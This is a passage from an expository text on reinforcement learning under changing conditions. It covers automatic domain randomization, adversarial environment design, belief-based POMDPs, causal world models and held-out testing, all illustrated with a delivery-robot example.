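For example, the program controls the size of the cube through a number λ, so the width is 57 mm × e^(0.15λ). Both limits of λ start at 0. If 240 tests at the upper limit average 23 successes, that limit rises to 0.02, and the program then draws widths between 57 and 57.17 mm. If the next 240 tests average 9 successes, the limit returns to 0, and the policy has to improve before the range can grow again. An average of 15 would have left the limit at 0.02.

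By the end of training, cube widths ranged from 49 to 66 mm, the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams, and simulated gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Reaching 66 mm in steps of 0.02 takes about 49 net increases, or nearly 12,000 tests of that one limit.

Akkaya and colleagues compared the methods on the simpler block task, with 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each new policy. The scores are average successes out of 50:

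| Ranges used in training | Training time | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned, as reported in 2018 | Not stated | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | None added | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen, new policy | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later in the same run | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
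| Automatic, longest-trained | Months, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training time, the policy trained on automatic ranges and the one trained on hand-chosen ranges scored similarly in simulation, but the first scored about five times as high on the robot. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so it tested the second policy on its own training distribution and the first on a distribution it had never trained on. The simulated scores did not predict that the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges would fail on the robot.

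Akkaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of training, which they measure as the average logarithm of the ranges' widths. On the program's internal scale, this average was at most 0.71 for the hand-chosen ranges. It was 1.13 for the automatic ranges after equal training time and 1.48 for the longest-trained version.

Chance can strongly affect the results of ten trials on a robot. The best policy reached the maximum of 50 successes in four trials but managed 13 or fewer in another four. The difference between 13.3 and 2.7 is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials, but the difference between the best policy and the 2018 result is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The best policy also had far more training than the others, so its lead over them does not measure the effect of automatic ranges alone. Each row of the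 table describes a single trained policy, and repeating the training might have given a different result.

The 2018 policy's fall from 18.8 to 4.0 shows how easily designers can create a perturbation themselves. Between the two tests, the researchers extended the rubber on the fingertips, fitted a larger pulley in the wrist and made other repairs and improvements to the equipment. They also changed the simulation, which explains why the simulated score fell too. Akkaya and colleagues presume these changes caused the drop.

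They give a similar reason for the poor result of the new policy with manually chosen ranges, which they had not retuned for the altered robot hand. The comparison therefore shows only that automatic ranges beat outdated manual ones. When the manual ranges still suited the hardware, a policy trained with them scored 18.8, higher than the 13.3 from two weeks of automatic training, although the policies also differed in their networks and computing power. Automatic ranges save the designer from retuning manually each time the robot changes.

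### The Rubik's cube and the rubber glove

Separate software worked out the moves needed to solve the Rubik's cube, and the policy controlled the hand that carried them out. A full scramble took 43 moves: 26 rotations of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. After about two weeks of training, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. Neither completed half the scramble in any of its 10 trials. The longest-trained policy averaged 26.8 moves, completing half the scramble in six trials and all of it in two. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras were used to estimate the angles instead, the same policy averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the full scramble.

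Akkaya and colleagues also tested the policy under disturbances it had not trained on. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several rotations and flips under each disturbance.

The demonstration did not include a count of successes, so it doesn't show how much the disturbances reduced performance. Some of the disturbances also resemble changes the policy had trained with. A glove alters friction, which varied during training, and a poke is similar to the random forces applied to the cube in training. Tied fingers are less like anything in training, so they are better evidence that the policy could handle changes its designers had not prepared for.

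### What the designer still has to choose

With automatic randomization, designers no longer have to guess how wide each range should be, but they do have to guess how well the policy must do before a range can grow. Suppose the delivery robot's program starts at p = 0.95 and, for simplicity, uses one threshold. It moves a limit outward as long as the robot's average reward at that limit is above the threshold.

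The upper limit soon reaches 1. With a threshold of 4, the lower limit stops at 0.7, where the bridge yields a reward of 4. The range from 0.7 to 1 is the designer's original narrow range, and the robot takes the bridge. With a threshold of 1, the lower limit continues below 0.6. The bridge's average reward over the range then drops below 6, so the robot switches to the road, which yields 6 for every value of p. The robot now passes every test, and the range grows to the maximum the designer has set. Her choice of threshold has determined the route, as her choice of range did before.

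The program widens a range when the policy can cope, regardless of how likely the new conditions are. If ice is hard to handle, the range may stop growing just before it includes ice. To catch this, the designer would have to compare the final limits with what she knows about the weather.

She must also decide which parameters to include. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot randomize effects that nobody has modelled. To cover some of these, they disturbed the simulated hand and cube with the outputs of a neural network whose weights they randomly redrew in each episode. This worked better than a trained adversary when they tested the policies in another simulation, and they suggest that diverse disturbances help more than strong ones. The disturbances could still act only through the hand's movements and through forces on the cube.

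The accuracy of the simulator also affects performance. On a simplified cube, adding a model of the tendons that link the finger joints and calibrating it to the real hand raised the average number of successful rotations from 4.8 to 14.3. Widening the parameter ranges alone would not have produced this improvement. The program draws most parameters independently, so it trains the hand on large, light cubes as often as on large, heavy ones. As with rectangular uncertainty sets, some of the training therefore covers combinations that rarely occur.

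Later methods automate other parts of the choice. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses DORAEMON, which searches for the most varied distribution under which the policy still succeeds at least half the time. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, use a neural network that can represent more complicated distributions than a separate range for each parameter. They train it to favour settings in which the policy earns high reward, with a bonus for variety. In both methods, the designer still supplies the parameters and decides how to trade variety against success.

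### Environments designed by another learner

Randomly generated environments rarely have structure. A program that scatters blocks over a grid could produce any maze, but it will almost never produce the long walls and dead ends that mazes have. An agent trained on these grids may therefore never practise finding its way around a long wall.

Dennis and colleagues call their alternative unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of the blocks, and a learning program chooses their values to suit the agent's current abilities. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three learners. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks, and the adversary builds the environments. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, which is how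 much more it could have earned:

$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U_\theta(\text{antagonist})-U_\theta(\text{protagonist})$$

θ stands for the environment's parameters and U_θ for the discounted reward an agent collects there. In practice, both agents make several attempts, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. The antagonist also tries to maximise regret, while the protagonist tries to minimise it.

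When the bridge is icy, a protagonist that crosses it earns 4 and an antagonist that takes the road earns 6, so the regret is 2 and the adversary has an incentive to propose ice. If the adversary trapped both robots at the fork, they would score the same and the regret would be zero. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the protagonist's reward has no such incentive to avoid impossible tasks.

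Regret can also order the tasks from easy to hard. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores best on easy tasks. The adversary's best option is then the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested this with agents that had to find a goal on a grid while seeing only the area around them. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time. They trained each method from five random starts and gave each resulting agent 10 attempts at several new layouts. On the two hardest layouts for which they state success rates, the results were:

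| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimises the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

The adversary in PAIRED was given no description of a maze, but it built structures in which the agent could learn to solve one. This reduced how much the designer had to anticipate, since she only had to let the positions of the blocks vary. But the agents still failed most of their attempts, and on the simplest new layouts, which differed only in the number of blocks, placing blocks at random worked about as well as PAIRED.

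Dennis and colleagues prove that if the learners reach an equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own policy, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Reinforcement learning does not always reach such an equilibrium. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the adversary must set more than 169 parameters for a maze before it receives any reward. The adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs.

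In a car-racing game, where the adversary defined each track by choosing 12 points, the protagonist fell behind early and never caught up. After 5 million training steps, it still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. These tracks kept producing regret, which the adversary was rewarded for, so it had no incentive to build others. Mediratta and colleagues propose rewarding the adversary for variety and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. They report that their modified versions match or exceed the best competing methods, which generate environments at random and then select or alter the useful ones.

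Even a perfect adversary can choose only among the environments that the parameters allow. The adversary in the grid experiments could build any arrangement of blocks, but it could not make the floor slippery, delay the agent's movements or change what counted as the goal. The labyrinth was new to the agent, but it consisted of the same blocks as the training environments. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unnecessary when the designer can easily list the important cases. It is most useful when she knows what can vary but cannot predict which combinations will be difficult.

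### How robot designers choose ranges now

Many recent robot projects use fixed ranges. For humanoid robots, the coefficient of friction underfoot runs from 0.3 to 1.2 in *ViLoMan* (2026), from 0.2 to 1.25 in *SSR* (2026), and from 0.2 to 1.5 in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *PHUMA* (2025), the coefficient of static friction runs from 0.3 to 1.6. The similar ranges suggest that ordinary floors are covered, but rubber on wet ice can have a coefficient of around 0.1, which is below all four.

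Designers often reuse ranges from earlier work. *PHUMA* takes its ranges from the BeyondMimic project, while *Learning What Matters* (2026) uses what it calls well-studied ranges from the software library mjlab. Ranges that have worked on one robot are a better starting point than a fresh guess, but a condition missing from the original list may also be missing from the training of many later robots.

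The lists of properties varied in training have become long. *SSR* also varies the mass of the robot's body, the strength of its motors, the delay of its actions and the position of its camera, among other things. It varies the camera's angle by up to one degree, which covers imprecise mounting but not the larger error caused by someone knocking the camera.

Some projects automate how quickly a range grows, while designers set its final width in advance. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies all the ranges, which reach their final widths when it equals 1. The coefficient increases by 0.01 when a simulated robot finishes an episode without falling and keeps close enough to the requested speed. Otherwise, it decreases by 0.01.

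Computing time constrains designers less than it once did. The Rubik's cube policy needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes, with randomized mass, friction and delays, and repeated pushes. Walking is an easier task than solving a cube with a robot hand, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a designer who can train a walking policy in minutes has time to try several sets of randomization ranges.

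Besides taking more time, too much variation can make a policy perform worse. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that very broad ranges can make a policy overcautious, much as the wider range sent the delivery robot to the road. Cha and colleagues measured the trade-off on a simulated TOCABI, a humanoid robot. They trained it with small, medium or large variations in friction, link masses and other parameters, then tested how closely it kept to a requested forward speed under normal conditions. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the medium ones and 0.27 with the wide ones.

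Designers also have to decide which parameters are worth varying. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five parameters for robots controlled by models that combine vision and language. Varying the camera's position and the height of the table improved success on the real robot more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

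Another option is to reduce guesswork by measuring the robot. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs test movements in which each physical parameter affects the motion differently, so that a program can estimate the parameters separately. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) uses a moderate amount of real data to fit a small set of parameters that account for the difference between simulator and robot. These measurements can replace guesses about the robot's current state, but they don't show how it will wear, and a good fit can quickly go out of date, as OpenAI's hand shows.

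### Disturbances that no parameter describes

Cha and colleagues argue that ordinary randomization has a limit that better ranges cannot remove. Like Pinto and colleagues, they treat changes in physical parameters as extra forces, here mostly torques (twisting forces) at the robot's joints. A simulator can produce only the torques its formulas allow, so if it treats the joints as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make them behave like springs.

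They therefore generate the extra torques with a small neural network, as Akkaya and colleagues did for the hand. The network receives the robot's state and outputs a disturbance for each joint. Its weights are randomized each episode, so the pattern of disturbances varies and no one has to collect real data to train the network.

One simulated test added springs to the joints, although no policy had trained with springs, and requested a speed of 0.8 metres per second. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, two collapsed and the third made no progress. The policies trained with random networks averaged 0.36 metres per second. The springs do not account for the whole difference, because even without them the ordinary policies averaged 0.42 metres per second and the random-network policies 0.83.

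Both methods worked when the real robot walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The researchers then changed the robot's feet, added batteries to its body and had it walk on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. The robot fell with all three ordinary policies but crossed the mat with all three policies trained with random networks.

This is good evidence that a designer can prepare a robot for some physical effects without naming them. She still has to set the size of the disturbances, here at most 50 newton-metres at each joint and 80 newtons on the body. Cha and colleagues also assumed that the simulator is nearly correct when the robot stands still in its normal posture, touching nothing.

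### Varying a language-model agent's tools

Developers of language-model agents get much of the variety in training by collecting many tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave rules for choosing tasks based on how often the model already succeeds at them. These rules resemble the thresholds in automatic randomization and have the same drawback.

A designer could also randomize the tools. Suppose she draws a command's failure rate uniformly between 0 and 20 per cent in each episode, and the agent has to issue the command 10 times. If failures are independent, an agent that never checks its results will complete all 10 in about 42 per cent of episodes, so training gives it a reason to check. But if every simulated failure produces an error message, the agent may learn to look only for error messages. To prepare it for a command that reports success but has done nothing, the designer would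 have to anticipate silent failures too.

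## Treating unknown changes as hidden variables

Anything that changes can be made part of the state, which gives defenders of the MDP a strong reply to the complaint that designers cannot list every change. If the bridge is sometimes icy, the designer adds a variable for ice, and if the ice depends on the weather, she adds the temperature. A change in the transition function then becomes an ordinary move from one state to another, and the enlarged process is stationary. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that acts in the wider world, the state could be that of the entire universe, as physicists conceive of it. Since physicists usually assume that the laws of nature are the same at all times, the transition function of this MDP never changes.

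Treating unknown changes as hidden variables is a sound defence of the formalism, because it lets an MDP represent any change in principle. (Researchers who think the formalism suits continual learning badly have other objections.) But an agent sees only a tiny part of the universe, and no designer could write down the rest, so the designer has to choose a few hidden variables and specify their possible values and the probability of each.

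### Contexts the agent cannot see

A contextual MDP splits the state into a context, which stays the same for a whole episode, and a part that can change at every step. For the delivery robot, the context is "dry" or "icy" and the other part is its position. If the robot can observe the context, it can learn a separate choice for each one; otherwise, the problem is a POMDP. Domain randomization creates a POMDP because the program draws friction and mass for every episode without revealing them. A policy with memory, such as the one that controlled OpenAI's robot hand, can partly infer them from what happens.

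The context can also change while the agent is working. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* represents this with a family of MDPs and random times, called change points, at which the environment switches from one MDP to another. The best policy may then depend on the whole history, and the survey describes the set of such policies as too large to search. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are more than a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

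Bayesian formulations replace the history with a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider a delivery rover whose designers prepared it for cities with mild weather and then sent it somewhere with different friction and visibility. The rover knows neither its exact state s nor which version of the environment, or domain σ, it is in. After taking action a and observing o′, it updates its belief b as follows:

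$$b_{\text{new}}(\sigma,s')\ \propto\ O(o'\mid s')\,\sum_{s}T_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)\,b(\sigma,s)$$

T_σ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in that domain. O is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the rover finally divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the ice is worse than before, so that an icy bridge holds with probability 0.5 and is worth 0. A dry bridge still holds with probability 0.95 and is worth 9. The robot begins the day with a belief of 0.2 that the bridge is icy. If it tries the bridge and falls, the new belief is

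$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.05}\approx0.71$$

If the robot crosses safely, its belief that there is ice drops to about 0.12. The ice is hidden, but the robot can always compute this belief, which changes according to fixed rules. The designer has turned a changing environment back into a stationary MDP whose states are beliefs.

If the robot believes the bridge is icy with probability b, the bridge is worth 9 − 9b and the road 6. Plotted against b, the value of the better choice falls in a straight line until b = 1/3 and then stays flat. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value keeps this kind of shape, with straight pieces and no downward bends, for any fixed number of steps. Standard POMDP planners rely on that shape, so designers can still use them when the domain is unknown. However, the result is purely theoretical, and exact planning over beliefs is feasible only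 in very small problems.

### What a sensor is worth

Let q be the probability that the bridge is icy on a given day, and suppose the robot makes one delivery. Without a sensor, it takes the bridge if 9(1 − q) is more than 6, which means q must be below 1/3. With a free and exact ice sensor, it takes the bridge on dry days and the road on icy ones, and earns 9(1 − q) + 6q, or 9 − 3q. The value of the sensor is the difference:

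| Probability of ice, q | Without sensor | With sensor | Value of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Information is most valuable when the robot is undecided and has no value if it could not change the robot's choice. If the sensor uses 0.1 in battery power, the robot should switch it on only when q is between 1/60 and about 0.97.

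The robot can also learn about the ice by trying the bridge. Suppose q = 0.35 and any ice lasts all day. For a single delivery, the robot should take the road, which is worth 6, because the bridge is worth only 5.85. For two deliveries, it should try the bridge first, then use it again if it held and take the road if it did not. This plan earns 12.65 on average, compared with 12 for taking the road twice. The designer does not have to program this experiment, because a robot that maximises expected reward under its belief will choose it.

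All of this depends on the prior belief that the designer gives the robot. If she sets q to 0, the sensor and the experiment are both worth nothing. Falling will not change the robot's belief either, because the update multiplies by the prior probability of ice, which is zero. With a prior of even 1 in 10,000, four falls in a row would raise that belief to about 0.5 and send the robot to the road, because a fall is ten times as likely on ice as on a dry bridge.

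Under this reply, the designer must therefore guess a prior instead of a list of changes. Everitt and colleagues, who represent unknown transitions and rewards with hidden parameters, note that someone must provide a probability distribution for each parameter. Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest that an agent with no prior knowledge could start with equal probabilities, but the probability of ice then depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If she lists "dry" and "icy", ice has probability 1/2 and the robot takes the road. If she splits "dry" into "dry and calm", "dry and windy" and "dry and foggy", the probability of ice falls to 1/4 and the robot takes the bridge.

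A prior has an advantage over a list because the designer doesn't have to name the cause of a change. She can treat p, the probability that the bridge holds, as hidden and give the robot a prior equivalent to having seen 19 crossings and one fall. After four real falls and no crossings, the robot's estimate of p is 19/24, or 0.79, and the bridge looks worse than the road for the next trip. This works whether the cause is ice, rotten planks or something she never considered. But if her prior is equivalent to 1,900 crossings and 100 falls, which gives the same starting estimate, the robot needs more than 375 falls to reach the same conclusion. Neither prior covers a change that doesn't affect p, such as a closed road.

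### When limited training hides the environment

A hidden variable can exist even when the world does not change. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that training in a limited number of environments makes even a fully observed problem partially observed for the learner. Many possible environments match everything the agent saw in training but differ elsewhere, and the agent cannot tell which of them it is in.

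They demonstrate this with a guessing game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture. The picture determines the answer, so this is an ordinary MDP in which the optimal policy names the right category on the first guess.

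Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label a fixed set of pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step, because the picture had not changed and a policy without memory gives the same answer to the same input. They compared DQN with an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake, and with another that ruled out each wrong answer and tried the next most likely one. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the new ones.

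If the first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures and γ is 0.99, DQN loses 10 per picture on average, because an agent that repeats a wrong answer forever loses 100. An agent that eliminates answers makes at most nine mistakes, so it loses less than 0.9 on average. Standard training gives the agent no reason to learn elimination, because an agent that has mastered the training pictures never needs a second guess.

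Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem at test time as an "epistemic POMDP", whose hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They start from a prior over possible MDPs and update it with the training experience. Each episode draws one MDP from the updated distribution and places the agent in it without revealing which one. They prove that if the real environment came from the prior, a policy's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best one for generalisation.

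In the guessing game, that policy is elimination. An agent without a memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the probabilities it assigns to the answers. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a picture being a T-shirt and 0.2 to it being a coat, it should guess "T-shirt" two thirds of the time. Ignoring discounting, it then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 for elimination.

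The best policy may choose actions that are not the best in any single environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a map. In every zoo, a robot that can read the map does better by using it, so training on a few zoos teaches the robot to read their maps. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

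This also weakens the case for relying on maximum-entropy training, which encourages randomness equally everywhere. An agent should act predictably in mazes like those it knows and explore at random in mazes where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general bonus for randomness, which ignores what the agent is unsure about, can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### Four policies in place of a posterior

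Computing the full range of possible MDPs is impractical for anything like a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It draws several random samples from the training levels, with repetition, and trains a separate policy on each. To combine the policies, it takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales these so that they add up to 1:

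$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose three policies turn left with probability 0.9 and a fourth turns right with probability 0.8. The combined policy turns left with probability 0.9/1.7, or 0.53. An average of the four would turn left with probability 0.73 and be more likely to repeat a mistake. Where all four policies agree, the combined policy matches them. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined policy, which makes it less likely to learn tricks that work only on its own levels.

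Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They chose games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the improvement did not come only from using several policies.

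LEEP makes its agents less likely to get stuck, but it does not teach them elimination, because the theory behind it concerns policies without memory. Ghosh's (2021) post, also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes it as only a crude approximation. The new levels in these tests also came from the same generator as the training levels. If every training level has a dry bridge, so does every level in a random sample of them, and nothing in training would make the four policies disagree about an icy one.

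### What an agent that handles every shift must know

Beliefs about hidden variables are useful only if the agent also knows what those variables do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask how much an agent must know to adapt to many changes without retraining. They answer with a theorem about causal models. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes, which a record of correlations does not. For example, white surfaces and falls are correlated in winter data, but a robot with a causal model can work out that painting a dry bridge white will not make falls more likely.

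The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent knows what has changed.
- The agent's average reward stays within δ of the best possible after every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. A local intervention alters one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as making the bridge icy whatever the weather. A mixture carries out one of several such interventions, with given probabilities.
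- The environment is not one of a negligible set of exceptions, in which a variable's effects happen to cancel out.

If all of these hold, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with a good enough causal model can find good policies under such shifts.

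The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent switches decisions, and the fork illustrates this. The robot's choice does not affect whether the bridge would have held, so the fork meets the theorem's condition on decisions. Suppose somebody tells the robot that she will ice the dry bridge with probability m. An observer who knows that a dry bridge is worth 9 and the road 6 sees the robot switch to the road once m exceeds 1/3. If an icy bridge is worth x, the two routes are equal when 9(1 − m) + xm = 6. With m = 1/3, x must be 0, so the observer can infer from the robot's choices that an icy bridge holds with probability 0.5. If the robot is allowed a regret of 0.3, it could switch anywhere between m = 0.30 and m = 0.37, and the observer could conclude only that the probability lies between about 0.45 and 0.54.

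Knowing what has changed makes the agent's task easier, so the conclusion also covers agents that adapt equally well without being told. But the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a causal model, not that the agent uses such a model to make decisions. It also requires the agent to adapt to an enormous set of shifts, and an agent that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the model. Even this set excludes changes to the reward and changes that add new variables to the environment, such as a new footpath.

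### Extensions to sequences of actions and hidden domains

The condition on decisions excludes ordinary MDPs, in which actions affect later states and, through them, the reward. Richens and Everitt expected that researchers could remove this condition. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves parts, and showed how to apply it to POMDPs.

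Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one fixed, fully observed environment. If it can achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, and always succeeds with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability, then its policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

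For n = 101 and δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.03 for a transition with probability 0.95 and about 0.005 for one with probability 0.001, which is several times the probability itself. So an agent can be competent at long tasks without having learned about rare events. Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. A designer should not take an agent's success at many tasks as evidence that it will cope with a perturbation such as ice.

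Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, also study agents that do not know which domain they are in. They prove that if two domains require different actions in the same state, any agent close enough to optimal in both must reach that state with different memory contents in each domain. They tested agents in a corridor that ends in a fork, where the controls for "up" and "down" were swapped in one of two domains. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19 per cent of episodes, worse than the 50 per cent it could have achieved by always choosing the same direction. An agent that received the last few steps as input succeeded in 88 per cent, and one told the domain always succeeded.

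Two recurrent networks, which keep a memory throughout the episode, scored 75 and 78 per cent. A similar network that was given the domain also scored only 78 per cent, so the recurrent agents' failures were probably due more to training than to missing information.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict the domain from the agents' internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, their predictions were no better than chance for any agent tested, since nothing in the corridor depends on the domain. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were right at least 97 per cent of the time. The theorem compares agents with one that knows the domain from the start, a standard no uninformed agent could meet at this fork. An agent that faces an unknown change has to give up some reward to find out about it, as the delivery robot does when it tests the bridge.

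### Where a causal model could come from

None of these theorems provides a training method. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not guarantee that it will. If several causal models fit the training data equally well, no algorithm can tell which is right without further assumptions. For example, data from a robot that has only crossed dry bridges are consistent with any effect ice might have.

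A learner may also be unable to predict the effects of its own actions from records of other agents' behaviour. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a POMDP, passive observation generally does not determine those effects.

 

Suppose human couriers test each white bridge with a foot and cross only if it feels firm. In their records, white bridges will hold as often as dry ones, and a robot that learns from those records will cross every white bridge it reaches. To learn what ice does, the robot needs data from crossings that did not depend on the foot test. It can easily collect such data in a simulator if the designer has included ice and modeled its effect correctly.

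## Testing on changes held back from training

A designer who has trained a robot on simulated ice must decide whether to release it. Its score on that ice shows how well it learned to handle a condition she included in training, but the robot will also meet conditions she left out. She can get some evidence about how it will handle those by keeping a few of the changes she thinks of, called held-out perturbations, only for testing.

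In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued that reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable to environment overfitting, which produces misleadingly high scores. They proposed testing on many environments drawn from a distribution. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers recommended problem generators whose parameters specify the variations a learner should withstand. Because the designer's guesses are then written down, other people can question them and add to them.

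### Dividing up a family of environments

A generator of this kind produces a family of MDPs. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write M_θ for the member with parameters θ, which can alter the rewards, transitions, starting state or observations. The designer draws one sample of θ for training, another for validation, which means comparing versions while she is still making changes, and a third for the final test. The generalization gap is the policy's average reward in the training sample minus its average over the whole family:

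$$\text{gap}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{\theta_i}(\pi)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

R_θ(π) is the average reward per episode of policy π in M_θ, θ₁ to θₙ are the training parameters, and Θ is the distribution they came from.

A policy with a small gap between training and test reward can be less useful than one with a larger gap. A robot that always takes the road earns 6 whatever the state of the bridge, so its gap is 0. A robot that averages 8.5 in training and 7 in the test has a gap of 1.5 but earns more in the test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend judging policies mainly by their test reward in specific settings, and using the gap to break ties or when assurance matters more than a high average.

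If all the samples come from the same ranges, the test mainly shows whether the agent memorised its training environments. Kirk and colleagues think every reinforcement learning experiment should include at least this check, but a release decision needs harder ones. They give an example with two parameters, friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The table adds a delay to their example:

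| Friction | Gravity | Delay | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1 | None | A new value inside the trained range |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | Familiar values in a new combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | None | A friction value outside the trained range |
| 1 | 1 | Half a second | A new kind of change |

Kirk and colleagues expect agents to handle new values inside the trained range most easily, values beyond the end of a numerical range less easily, and unfamiliar categories, such as a type of object the agent has never seen, least easily. They see no reason to expect a standard policy to behave correctly at entirely unseen values without prior knowledge, assumptions about the variation or some way of adapting. A thousand passed tests with new friction values are therefore little evidence of how a robot will handle delays.

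To hold back a whole kind of change, the designer needs a simulator that can produce it. To hold back delay, for example, she needs a delay parameter that she can keep at zero throughout training. Environments generated from random seeds often lack such controls, because she can't tell from a seed number what is unusual about the level it produces. Ease of programming also affects what testers vary. Of the benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 76 per cent could vary the states but only 35 per cent could vary the transitions, which usually takes more engineering.

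### Preparing the test

If the designer wants to release the delivery robot for one winter, she should write down her claim before she sees any test results, for example that the robot will fail on less than 1 per cent of deliveries in this town between November and March. She also has to define failure. She should decide whether a parcel that arrives an hour late counts as delivered before she has a reason to prefer one answer.

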